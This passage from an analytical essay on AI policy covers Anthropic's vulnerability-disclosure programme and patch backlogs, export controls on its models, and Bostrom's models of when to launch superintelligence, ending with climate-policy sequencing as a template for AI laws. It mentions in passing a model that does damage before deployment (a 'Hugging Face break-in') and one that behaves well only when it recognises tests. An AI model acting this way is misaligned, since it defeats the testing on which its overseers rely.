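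His criticism of the quality of the reports is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed 6 as minor and had yet to judge the other 9. VulnCheck sells data about flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a reason to present the numbers in their own favor. But even by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

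VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and knows of attackers using only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that defenders patched many of these flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the project.

### A hundred repairs a month

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists Anthropic's totals on 22 May as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 532 more, or 3.24 a day, while receiving new reports more than six times as fast. At that rate of patching, they would fix just under 400 flaws in four months.

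Suppose the maintainers had known about all 5,087 flaws from the start. If r is the number of repairs a day, T the interval in days and 45 the days users need to install a patch, the number of repairs that protect users in time is

R = r × (T − 45)

With T = 122, R is 3.24 × 77, or about 250.

| | Repairs in time | Share of reported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Four months at the current rate | 250 | 5% |
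| Eight months at the current rate | 640 | 13% |
| Four months at ten times the rate | 2,500 | 49% |

Even with twice the time, the maintainers would fix only about one flaw in eight before attackers caught up. At the current rate, they would need almost four years to patch the flaws still open on 2 November.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every report equally, when some are false, many are minor, and maintainers can fix the worst first. Even so, they had patched only 75 of about 530 serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

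Defenders are therefore now held back by checking and patching flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic agrees, and reports that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Its own checking is also slow. According to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

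Companies repair their own code much faster than the open-source projects do. In three weeks, business customers using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws, about 30 times the open-source projects' weekly rate. They didn't need early access for this, because the tool used a model that was already public.

AI could also write more of the patches, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos for that. But AI-written patches need careful checking, because a maintainer who trusts a bad patch is worse off than one who knows the flaw is still there. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved, and some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the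 flaw in place. The researchers chose hard cases, though, and newer models may do better.

Glasswing's original budget doesn't reflect this shortage of people to fix flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. The donations would pay about 27 engineers for a year at $150,000 each. Partners can use the model to repair flaws as well as find them, but volunteers still have to check the submissions.

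### Choosing the defenders

Early access protects outsiders best when it goes to organisations that maintain shared code. When the Linux Foundation helps fix a flaw in Linux, most of the world's servers benefit, whereas a bank that fixes a flaw in its own payment system mainly benefits itself and its customers.

Admitting more organisations speeds up repair but gives criminals more ways to gain access. In an invented example where each organisation has a 0.1 percent chance a month of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one leak over four months is 18 percent with 50 organisations and 55 percent with 200. Such a leak would be less serious than a theft of the model itself, because partners use Mythos over the internet without holding a copy, and Anthropic can close an account once it notices the misuse.

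This is a good reason to start small and to require strong security from members. Unfortunately, that requirement favours large organisations, since a volunteer who alone maintains a vital piece of code may have no security staff.

### The government as gatekeeper

Anthropic chose the first partners itself, though it was already discussing the model with US officials. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives the government a larger role. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies were to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would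 also help choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the restricted release, and the public may have to wait longer. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that businesses that rely on these models but don't build them could get the models' new abilities later.

The government's turn also takes time that other defenders need. If rivals keep advancing at the same speed, 30 of the 122 days pass before anyone outside the government can start. Allowing 45 days for installation leaves 47 days for patching, enough for about 150 repairs at the current open-source rate instead of 250. Federal agencies can secure their own systems in those 30 days, but they maintain little of the software that everyone else uses.

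Foreign governments have a further reason to worry, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. A month of exclusive access to the best hacking model would help it do both. The order requires the framework to include "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model but doesn't define them.

The order also states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones.

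The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined its legal basis. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce Department official later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to. So little is public that outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the withdrawal.

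Access came back in stages. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved organisations about a week before the controls ended, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic described the group as "a set of US organizations". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported, and OpenAI did so at first.

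American customers lost Fable 5 for as long as foreign ones did, though the government had aimed its order at foreigners. Small firms probably suffered more than large ones, which often have contracts with several AI suppliers and engineers who can switch between them. A small firm that has built its product on one model may have to stop work. Foreign organisations that depended on Mythos 5 fared worst, because the approved American ones got it back first.

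Those American organisations gained about a week in which they could use Mythos 5 and foreign defenders could not. The government gained influence over who gets such models. Rivals may have gained some of Anthropic's customers, although OpenAI also faced limits.

The withdrawal probably did little harm to open-source security. Maintainers already had hundreds of unpatched reports to work through, so 19 days without new ones would hardly have slowed them. It more likely hurt partners who were scanning and repairing their own systems.

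### Protection for everyone, or a head start for the large

Supporters of selective access can point to wolfSSL, open-source security code used in billions of devices. Anthropic used Mythos to find a flaw in it that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers patched it, so people whose devices have the update are now safer, wherever they live and whether or not they pay Anthropic. If Anthropic had given everyone Mythos on the first day, criminals could have found the flaw at the same time as the maintainers. On this view, it makes sense to give large organisations access first, because each one protects so many people.

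The argument works less well for software that only one organisation uses. If a large bank fixes its own systems and a small bank can't, criminals may turn to the small one. Early access would then move some of the harm instead of preventing it. Quartz reported that large banks have passed findings on to community and regional banks. This helps with software that both large and small banks use, but not with flaws in systems that only the small bank has.

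Members may also gain commercially. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and months of experience with the strongest model should help them improve those products before competitors without access can. Amazon and Google, two other launch partners, are major investors in Anthropic. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose its partners to favour them, since any sensible list would include companies whose software so many people use. But Anthropic has a conflict of interest when it decides which businesses can defend themselves first, because some of them are its owners and customers.

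The case for selecting who gets early access is strong for shared code but weaker for private systems, where large organisations do get an advantage. Comparing break-ins at programme members with those at similar organisations outside it would show how large that advantage is.

Anthropic and the government have both tried to reach smaller defenders. Anthropic's scanning service is free for open-source projects that join. The June order requires agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate patches and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A ready-to-install patch will probably help a rural hospital more than access to Mythos, because the hospital may have nobody who can use the model.

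The volunteers who maintain shared code benefit from the free scans, but they also have to deal with the results. Cornelißen reports that on 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of minor and medium flaws because it was receiving an "avalanche" of reports from many sources. People who find such flaws must now post them publicly, where attackers can read them as soon as the maintainers do.

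## How delay divides the old, the young and the unborn

Although an organisation can usually catch up after getting a new model a few months late, people who die during the delay never benefit from the model. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. Some people would therefore die because of a delay, even if it made the launch safer for everyone else. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal.

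In the paper, the best launch date is the one that would give the most years of good life, counting only people who are alive now. That date is different for the old and the young, and the advice changes completely if people not yet born count too.

### Now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people launch superintelligence either today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People that age have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and at that rate a life would last 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Even with a 97 percent chance of failure, launching gives an average of 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people would have without it.

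The general rule is that launching now increases expected quality-adjusted life if the risk of death is below

1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. At a constant mortality m, people live 1/m years on average, so the fraction compares the life people have with the life they might get. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent.

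The 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to stop, the limit falls to 33 percent. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, Bostrom's medium case, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The limit is then 44 percent. A launch with a 25 percent chance of killing everyone would still be within both of these lower limits.

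### Waiting until it is safer

In the next version, people can choose the date. Safety work reduces the risk every year, while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting makes sense until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 if it removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. For people with 40 years left, p* is then 18.6 percent. Above that level, another year of safety work saves more expected life than the year's ordinary deaths cost. Below it, the deaths cost more.

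These are the best waiting times for several starting risks, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

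Fast safety work soon makes the risk acceptable, but when the work is very slow, waiting lowers the risk so little that launching at once is often the best choice in the model, even at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone.

The results also depend on how long people live after a successful launch. If success adds only 20 years of life, the same formula gives a p* of 6.4 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the best wait is then about 11 years instead of 8 months.

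The recommended wait depends most on the assumptions when safety work is slow. With a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year, adding a 3 percent discount rate raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. Also assuming that life after the launch is twice as good brings it back to zero.

### Fast first, then a short pause

Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. The first ends when developers have a superintelligent system they could deploy. In the second, they delay deploying it. He expects the second phase to begin with a burst of safety progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", because researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. In his illustrative scenarios, safety work removes risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years and 25 percent for the year after that. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent for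 five years, and to 2 percent from then on.

Suppose the system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year until the system exists. The risk is then about 30 percent when the system arrives, 21 percent after a pause of 0.3 years, and 15 percent a year after that, which is the best time to launch under the model. In most of the scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

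If people can also speed up the first phase, they often should. With a starting risk of 20 percent in the same scenario, the best plan is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Building the system quickly helps because a year of safety work achieves more once the system exists.

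The plan relies on a windfall whose size nobody has measured. It also places all the danger from the system at launch, but in Gan's model danger builds up throughout development, so safety research is most valuable early. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a system can also do damage before its developer deploys it. Developers would also have to be willing to pause, even though Bostrom himself estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead.

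Another version of the model includes safety tests. Developers launch if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which works better than fixing a date in advance. But the tests in the model can rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. A system that recognises tests and behaves well during them would be even harder to judge.

### Who gains from an earlier date

Suppose a year's delay would raise the chance of surviving the launch from 90 to 91 percent, a relative improvement of 1.1 percent. But a person has to live through that year to benefit.

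| | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying during the year | 0.07% | 5% |
| Chance of surviving a launch now | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of living through the year and then surviving the launch | 90.9% | 86.5% |

Waiting is good for a 20-year-old and bad for an 80-year-old. It changes from good to bad when a person's yearly risk of dying reaches 1.1 percent, which happens at around 60 for Americans. A seriously ill 30-year-old could already be above that level, in which case waiting would be bad for them too.

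The young and the old disagree about much more than one year of delay. If safety work keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 20-year-old is best off waiting 15 to 20 years, until the risk is between 1 and 2 percent. Most of today's 80-year-olds would be dead by then.

How much the 80-year-old loses by waiting depends on how many years a successful launch would give her. If she has nine years left and success means 1,400 more, she loses about 49 years of expected life from a year's delay. If success adds only 20 years, she loses about six months.

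Better medicine could bring the two sides closer together. Bostrom imagines a breakthrough that cuts age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The omission is serious because the case for hurrying assumes that most people alive today will otherwise die at about the usual age.

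### Income

Bostrom argues that poor people would also gain from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and on average will die sooner. Populations in poor countries are younger, which narrows the gap in remaining years of life but doesn't close it. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about income by a different route. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. An average American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected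 loss rises to 12 percent and people should stop at once.

As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. If their priorities shift slowly, they should use the AI for 40 years, which multiplies their consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If their priorities shift faster, they should stop after 4.5 years, which carries a total extinction risk of 4 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that a risk-averse planner accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

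In the more cautious version of Jones's model, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times her yearly consumption and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept at most about 0.8 percent.

In Jones's model too, longer lives raise the acceptable risk, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money. He told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, that halving mortality raises it from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. His model doesn't include the option of waiting for safer AI. Houlden (2024) added that option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing was best in some cases.

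The argument about the poor has a weakness, because Bostrom sets aside differences between countries in who benefits, and Jones gives everyone the same growth rate. A failed launch would kill people everywhere on the same day, but the treatments might take decades to reach a poor country. Suppose an 80-year-old there has nine years left and one chance in a thousand of living until the treatments arrive. At a 10 percent risk, launching now gives her an average of 0.9 × (9 + 0.001 × 1,400), or about 9.4 years. The rule counts this as a gain, although she will almost certainly get nothing from the launch except the risk.

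### Average years and actual people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that the paper measures people's well-being and ignores most of what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. He predicts that ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of everyone being killed in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

Häggström also points out that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is misleading in this respect, because a 20-year-old who would rather wait cannot refuse a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation.

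Bostrom answered similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that he doesn't believe only existing people count, and that one can work out who would gain from a decision without settling who should make it. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the paper calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that qualification, and a policymaker may well remember only the analogy.

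Another objection follows from a footnote in the paper, according to which the risk in the rule can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Under the rule, killing 97 percent of people would then be worthwhile if the other 3 percent got 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept.

Killing people deliberately is arguably worse than exposing everyone, including yourself, to the same danger, but the original gamble has the worse likely outcome. It will probably leave nobody alive, while survivors numbering three percent of humanity, about 250 million people, could have children and rebuild. The rule only adds up years of life, so its result doesn't depend on how unequally people share them or whether humanity survives.

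Bostrom's later versions partly address this by giving less weight to each additional year in an already long life. They also assume that life after the launch is twice as good. If the risk is 50 percent and there is no prospect of reducing it, launching at once is still the best option in these versions. But Bostrom says that none of these models is enough to support a particular policy.

Some people think that about 70 years is a full life, and that living much longer adds little. On this view the old have already had a full life and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, so the best date would be much later. Bostrom thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. That's plausible, but it again assumes that the launch succeeds and the cures reach everyone.

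### People not yet born

Bostrom's best-known earlier argument supports patience. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the stars in our part of the universe could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Even at that rate, a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of those lives, because galaxies last for billions of years, while extinction loses all of them.

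One percent of a billion years is 10 million years. So if future people count as much as we do, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the example of the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old, a one-year delay cuts the risk by one percentage point.

The two papers differ in whose lives they count, but they don't contradict each other. The earlier one already said that anyone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed.

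A simple timing rule shows how much this matters. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, humanity faces a constant background danger, for example from nuclear war, until a successful launch of superintelligence removes it. If the background hazard is λ a year and safety work reduces the launch risk at rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

λ / (λ + r)

At that point, waiting a little longer improves the odds of a safe launch by exactly as much as the background danger reduces the odds of reaching launch. The formula also works for one person, with λ as their yearly chance of dying, as long as a successful launch makes the remaining danger negligible. The table assumes that a launch today would carry a 10 percent risk and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

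| Whose survival counts | Yearly background danger | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 80-year-old | 5% | 32% | none |
| The average person alive today | 2.5% | 19% | none |
| A 20-year-old | 0.07%, rising with age | 1–2% | 15–20 years |
| Humanity, higher danger | 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years |
| Humanity, lower danger | 0.01% | 0.1% | 44 years |

The two figures for humanity's background risk are assumed, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is around 0.1 percent, the best launch date is nearly the same for the 20-year-old and for future generations. Even for humanity as a whole, the best wait is decades rather than millions of years, because the risk of waiting eventually exceeds the remaining risk of launching.

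People alive today could accept some of this delay without giving up much. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. The risk at launch fell from 18.6 to about 6.3 percent, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. So the advice to hurry depends on giving future people almost no weight.

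### When faster progress is safer

Delay also endangers future generations if other threats remain in the meantime. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study technology as a whole and give two reasons why faster progress can make a catastrophe less likely. Society spends less time at each dangerous stage, which reduces state risk. It also gets richer sooner, which makes it willing to give up more for safety. According to the abstract of a later version, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and "may easily be high" once any risky technology exists.

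Step risk normally doesn't depend on speed. But according to a passage from the paper in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), hurrying adds risk if working twice as fast makes each month more than twice as dangerous.

In the earlier invented example, a one-year move to the next system gave a cumulative hazard of 0.12, with 0.06 from the existing system and 0.06 from the move. Suppose that moving twice as fast doubles the hazard of the move. A six-month move then gives 0.03 from the existing system and 0.12 from the move, for a total of 0.15. A two-year move gives 0.12 from the existing system and 0.03 from the move, which is also 0.15. Moving faster or slower than one year is therefore more dangerous.

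Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results make a stronger case for general economic growth than for a faster AI race. Their first argument is about speeding up all technologies together, including those that protect people. Their second assumes that society chooses its safety policy well as it gets richer, but AI companies under pressure from rivals may not choose well.

### What people say they want

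Polls don't clearly show the old pressing for speed and the young for caution, which is what would happen if people followed the interests that these models assign to them. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. A majority that large almost certainly includes most older people.

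Whether older or younger Americans worry more about AI depends on the question. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 61 percent of Americans under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42 percent of those aged 65 and over. But in a 2023 Pew survey, 61 percent of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 42 percent of those under 30.

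None of these questions mentioned a chance of living for centuries or a risk of extinction, so they are a poor test of the models. Bostrom also warns that people's stated views may not match their own interests, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is and care about their parents and grandchildren.

The reason so few older people want to hurry is probably that they don't expect AI to cure ageing in time for them, or don't think about AI in those terms at all. Indifference to a longer life seems a less likely explanation. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

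People's concern for the unborn also depends on how researchers ask about it. Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people didn't judge human extinction to be uniquely bad when simply asked about it, but many more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

The age of the people in charge might also matter. Bostrom worries that if they are never very old or very sick, each new group could find its own reasons to postpone the launch again. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic are racing instead, even though their heads are in their early forties and so, by the yearly mortality test, would gain from waiting.

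## Building AI rules in steps

In Gan's model, a common limit on speed reduces the danger far more than audits do, but so far the companies have agreed only to audits. Governments have had a similar problem with climate change. Economists have long recommended a price on carbon emissions, either as a tax or through permits that companies trade, but polluting industries have often been strong enough to stop it. Some governments started with measures easier to pass, such as subsidies for wind and solar power, and introduced a carbon price years later.

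The easier measures may have made the harder one possible. Policy sequencing means ordering policies so that each one makes the next, stricter one easier to adopt. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues developed a general theory of it in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and set it out in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018).

### How an easy step can lead to a hard one

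Pahle and colleagues describe four barriers to a strict climate policy. Clean technology may cost too much. The industries that would lose are few and well organised, while the people who would gain are scattered across the world or not yet born. The responsible agency may lack experts. A country that adopts such a policy alone may lose factories to countries without one.

A policy can be only as strict as its lowest limit allows. In an invented example, voters would tolerate a carbon price of €60 a tonne, the agency could prevent cheating up to €40, and industry would block anything above €20. The price can be €20 at most. If subsidies create enough clean-energy companies to raise industry's limit to €70, the price can rise to €40. After that, hiring inspectors would help more than further subsidies.

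Hardly any organised group profits from climate policy at the start, while established industries have a lot to lose. The first policies should therefore generally aim to build up new interest groups and win over old ones, as Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) recommends.

*Inefficient Policies in the Green Transition* (Dodyk, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show when this succeeds. In the model, most legislators represent districts that depend on polluting industry, and they care only about their districts' income. A government that wants a carbon tax first offers a subsidy for clean equipment, with a low tax or none. It makes the subsidy just large enough for the legislator in the middle to accept. Districts that can switch more easily than that legislator's district take the subsidy and invest. In the next period, clean districts are in the majority and vote for the full tax.

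The plan fails if clean technology is too expensive or doesn't work well enough. Even if the plan would work, a government may decide the subsidies waste too much money. Polluters' expectations can also decide the outcome, because if they are convinced a tax is coming, more of them invest early and fewer are left to oppose it.

### Germany and California

Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed a fixed price to anyone supplying renewable power. Solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour that year, while large solar plants later cost about €70. (Pahle and colleagues give €7, apparently a slip for 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.) Much of the fall in cost came from global markets, but the law also created manufacturers and investors outside the big utilities who became a strong political force defending it. Germany raised its target for renewable electricity from 20 percent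 by 2020 to 30 percent, and then to at least 80 percent by 2050. In 2021 it put a price on carbon from heating and transport.

Electricity customers paid for the guaranteed prices through a surcharge, which rose by 47 percent between 2012 and 2013. After a public outcry, the government moved from fixed prices to auctions. It had also exempted heavy industry from the surcharge to avoid a fight, so households and small firms were in effect paying for the consent of large ones. By 2016 more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, paid a reduced surcharge or none. If all of them had paid nothing, everyone else's surcharge would have been a third higher than with no exemptions.

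California began regulating air pollution in the 1960s, so it had an experienced agency long before it had a climate policy. It limited emissions from new cars in 2002, passed a law to cut its total emissions in 2006, and later added a carbon market. In 2010 opponents tried to undo the climate law in a referendum, and the state's clean-energy companies helped defeat them.

These cases fit the theory well, but Pahle and colleagues chose them because they were leaders in climate policy, and concede that explanations after the fact need further testing. In *Starting low, reaching high*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) interviewed 19 experts on the European Union's carbon market and renewable energy rules, and found that early versions of these policies had helped make later ones stricter. This was not a severe test either, because the researchers chose policies they expected to fit the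 theory, and Germans were overrepresented among the experts.

### A test across countries

*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), provides a larger test. It sorts national climate policies into eight types, such as regulations, subsidies and carbon pricing, and six sectors, such as transport and buildings. A country's score is the number of the 48 combinations of type and sector it has used.

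They looked first at 15 large emitters that had adopted a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In 12 of them, carbon pricing generally came after all seven other types of policy. The average gap between other policies and the carbon price ranged from about 5 years in European Union member states to 18 years in Canada.

The economists then paired each adopter with a randomly chosen country that had no carbon price by that year, and repeated this 1,000 times. Adopters had used about 11 more combinations on average, a statistically significant difference. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, though that result was less robust.

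Linsenmeier and colleagues don't claim that the earlier policies caused the later one. When they accounted for differences between countries, such as income and fossil fuel reserves, the link weakened. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass other policies first to prepare for it. And easy policies would come first even if they did nothing to help the hard one, just as most people own a bicycle before they own a car.

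The sample has problems too. Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain all got their carbon price from one European decision in 2003, so the 15 countries represent only 11 separate decisions. The study also leaves out Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, which taxed carbon in the early 1990s, because the data on their other policies are incomplete. These four are the most likely to have taxed carbon without a long build-up. The study shows that large emitters usually adopt carbon pricing late, but it gives only modest support to the idea that the earlier steps helped.

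### When the first step costs too much or wins too few friends

Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argue in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* that California and the European Union overcame political resistance by building climate policy in steps, but that this also led to excess profits and lock-in.

Excess profits arise when government support outlasts the need for it. Suppose a government guarantees owners of new solar plants €300 per megawatt-hour for 20 years, and the cost of power from new plants then falls from €280 to €150. Owners who build at the lower cost before the government reduces the guarantee make €150 per megawatt-hour instead of €20, and customers pay the guaranteed price for 20 years.

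Lock-in happens when the supporters of one step oppose the next. Pahle and colleagues report, on evidence they call anecdotal, that German renewable energy companies resisted a stricter carbon price that would have replaced their subsidies. The companies wanted a clean energy system, but they also wanted to keep the subsidies.

Sometimes an early step creates too little support to survive. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered American companies clean energy tax incentives worth up to $730 billion over ten years, by one estimate. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs were due to go to districts with Republican representatives. Supporters of the law hoped those representatives would defend it.

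In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy* (Mihan and Fankhauser) identified 32 Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. But Congress ended many of the act's incentives early that year. Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex* notes that all 14 remaining Republicans who had asked their leader in 2024 to keep the tax credits voted for the package that would repeal them.

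In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*, the political scientists Bergquist and Shepherd looked for the missing support by comparing voters in counties that had received clean-energy factories with voters in similar counties that hadn't. They found no gain for the Democrats in the 2024 presidential election. They also interviewed people near two of Ford's battery plants. Local leaders liked the jobs but mostly credited their state government. Many of the future factory workers had not yet moved to the area, while residents who disliked the project already lived there. In Marshall Township, Michigan, three opponents of the plant won seats on the township board.

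A first step therefore seems to need beneficiaries who know where their benefits come from and can organise quickly. It may also need more than three years.

### Why early choices last

A policy that survives its first years can become very hard to reverse. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains this with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final share of red could be anything, but early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, red has a 75 percent chance of ending up in the majority, and if the first two are red, the chance is 87.5 percent. An extra red ball raises red's share from 50 to 67 percent if it is added at the start, but only to 50.05 percent if it is added when the urn holds 500 of each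 colour.

Economists call this increasing returns, because each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson takes four causes from research on technology. People have already paid the set-up costs, they have learned how to use what they have, it works better when others use it too, and they expect it to win. A law can work the same way. Companies hire staff and write procedures to comply with it, officials learn to enforce it, and neighbouring governments copy it because companies prefer a single set of forms.

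Some economists object that investors who look far enough ahead will pay for the better technology even if it starts slowly. Pierson replies that this kind of correction is much weaker in politics. Politicians often think only as far as the next election, and nobody can buy shares in a better law and profit when it passes.

This process protects good and bad early rules equally. It also means legislators should take more care over the form of a first AI law than over its strictness, which is usually easier to change later.

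### From California to Illinois

AI rules face versions of the same four barriers. Nobody has a cheap and reliable way to measure how dangerous a model is. The developers are few, rich and well organised, while the risk falls on everyone else. Few officials have worked with the strongest models, and foreign rivals may not follow the same rules. A modest first law could help with most of these barriers by training officials and creating demand for better tests.

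Three American states have taken steps that look like a sequence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days and must not punish employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Each company writes its own framework and can change it later if it publishes the change and the reasons.

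New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the law also requires published frameworks but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

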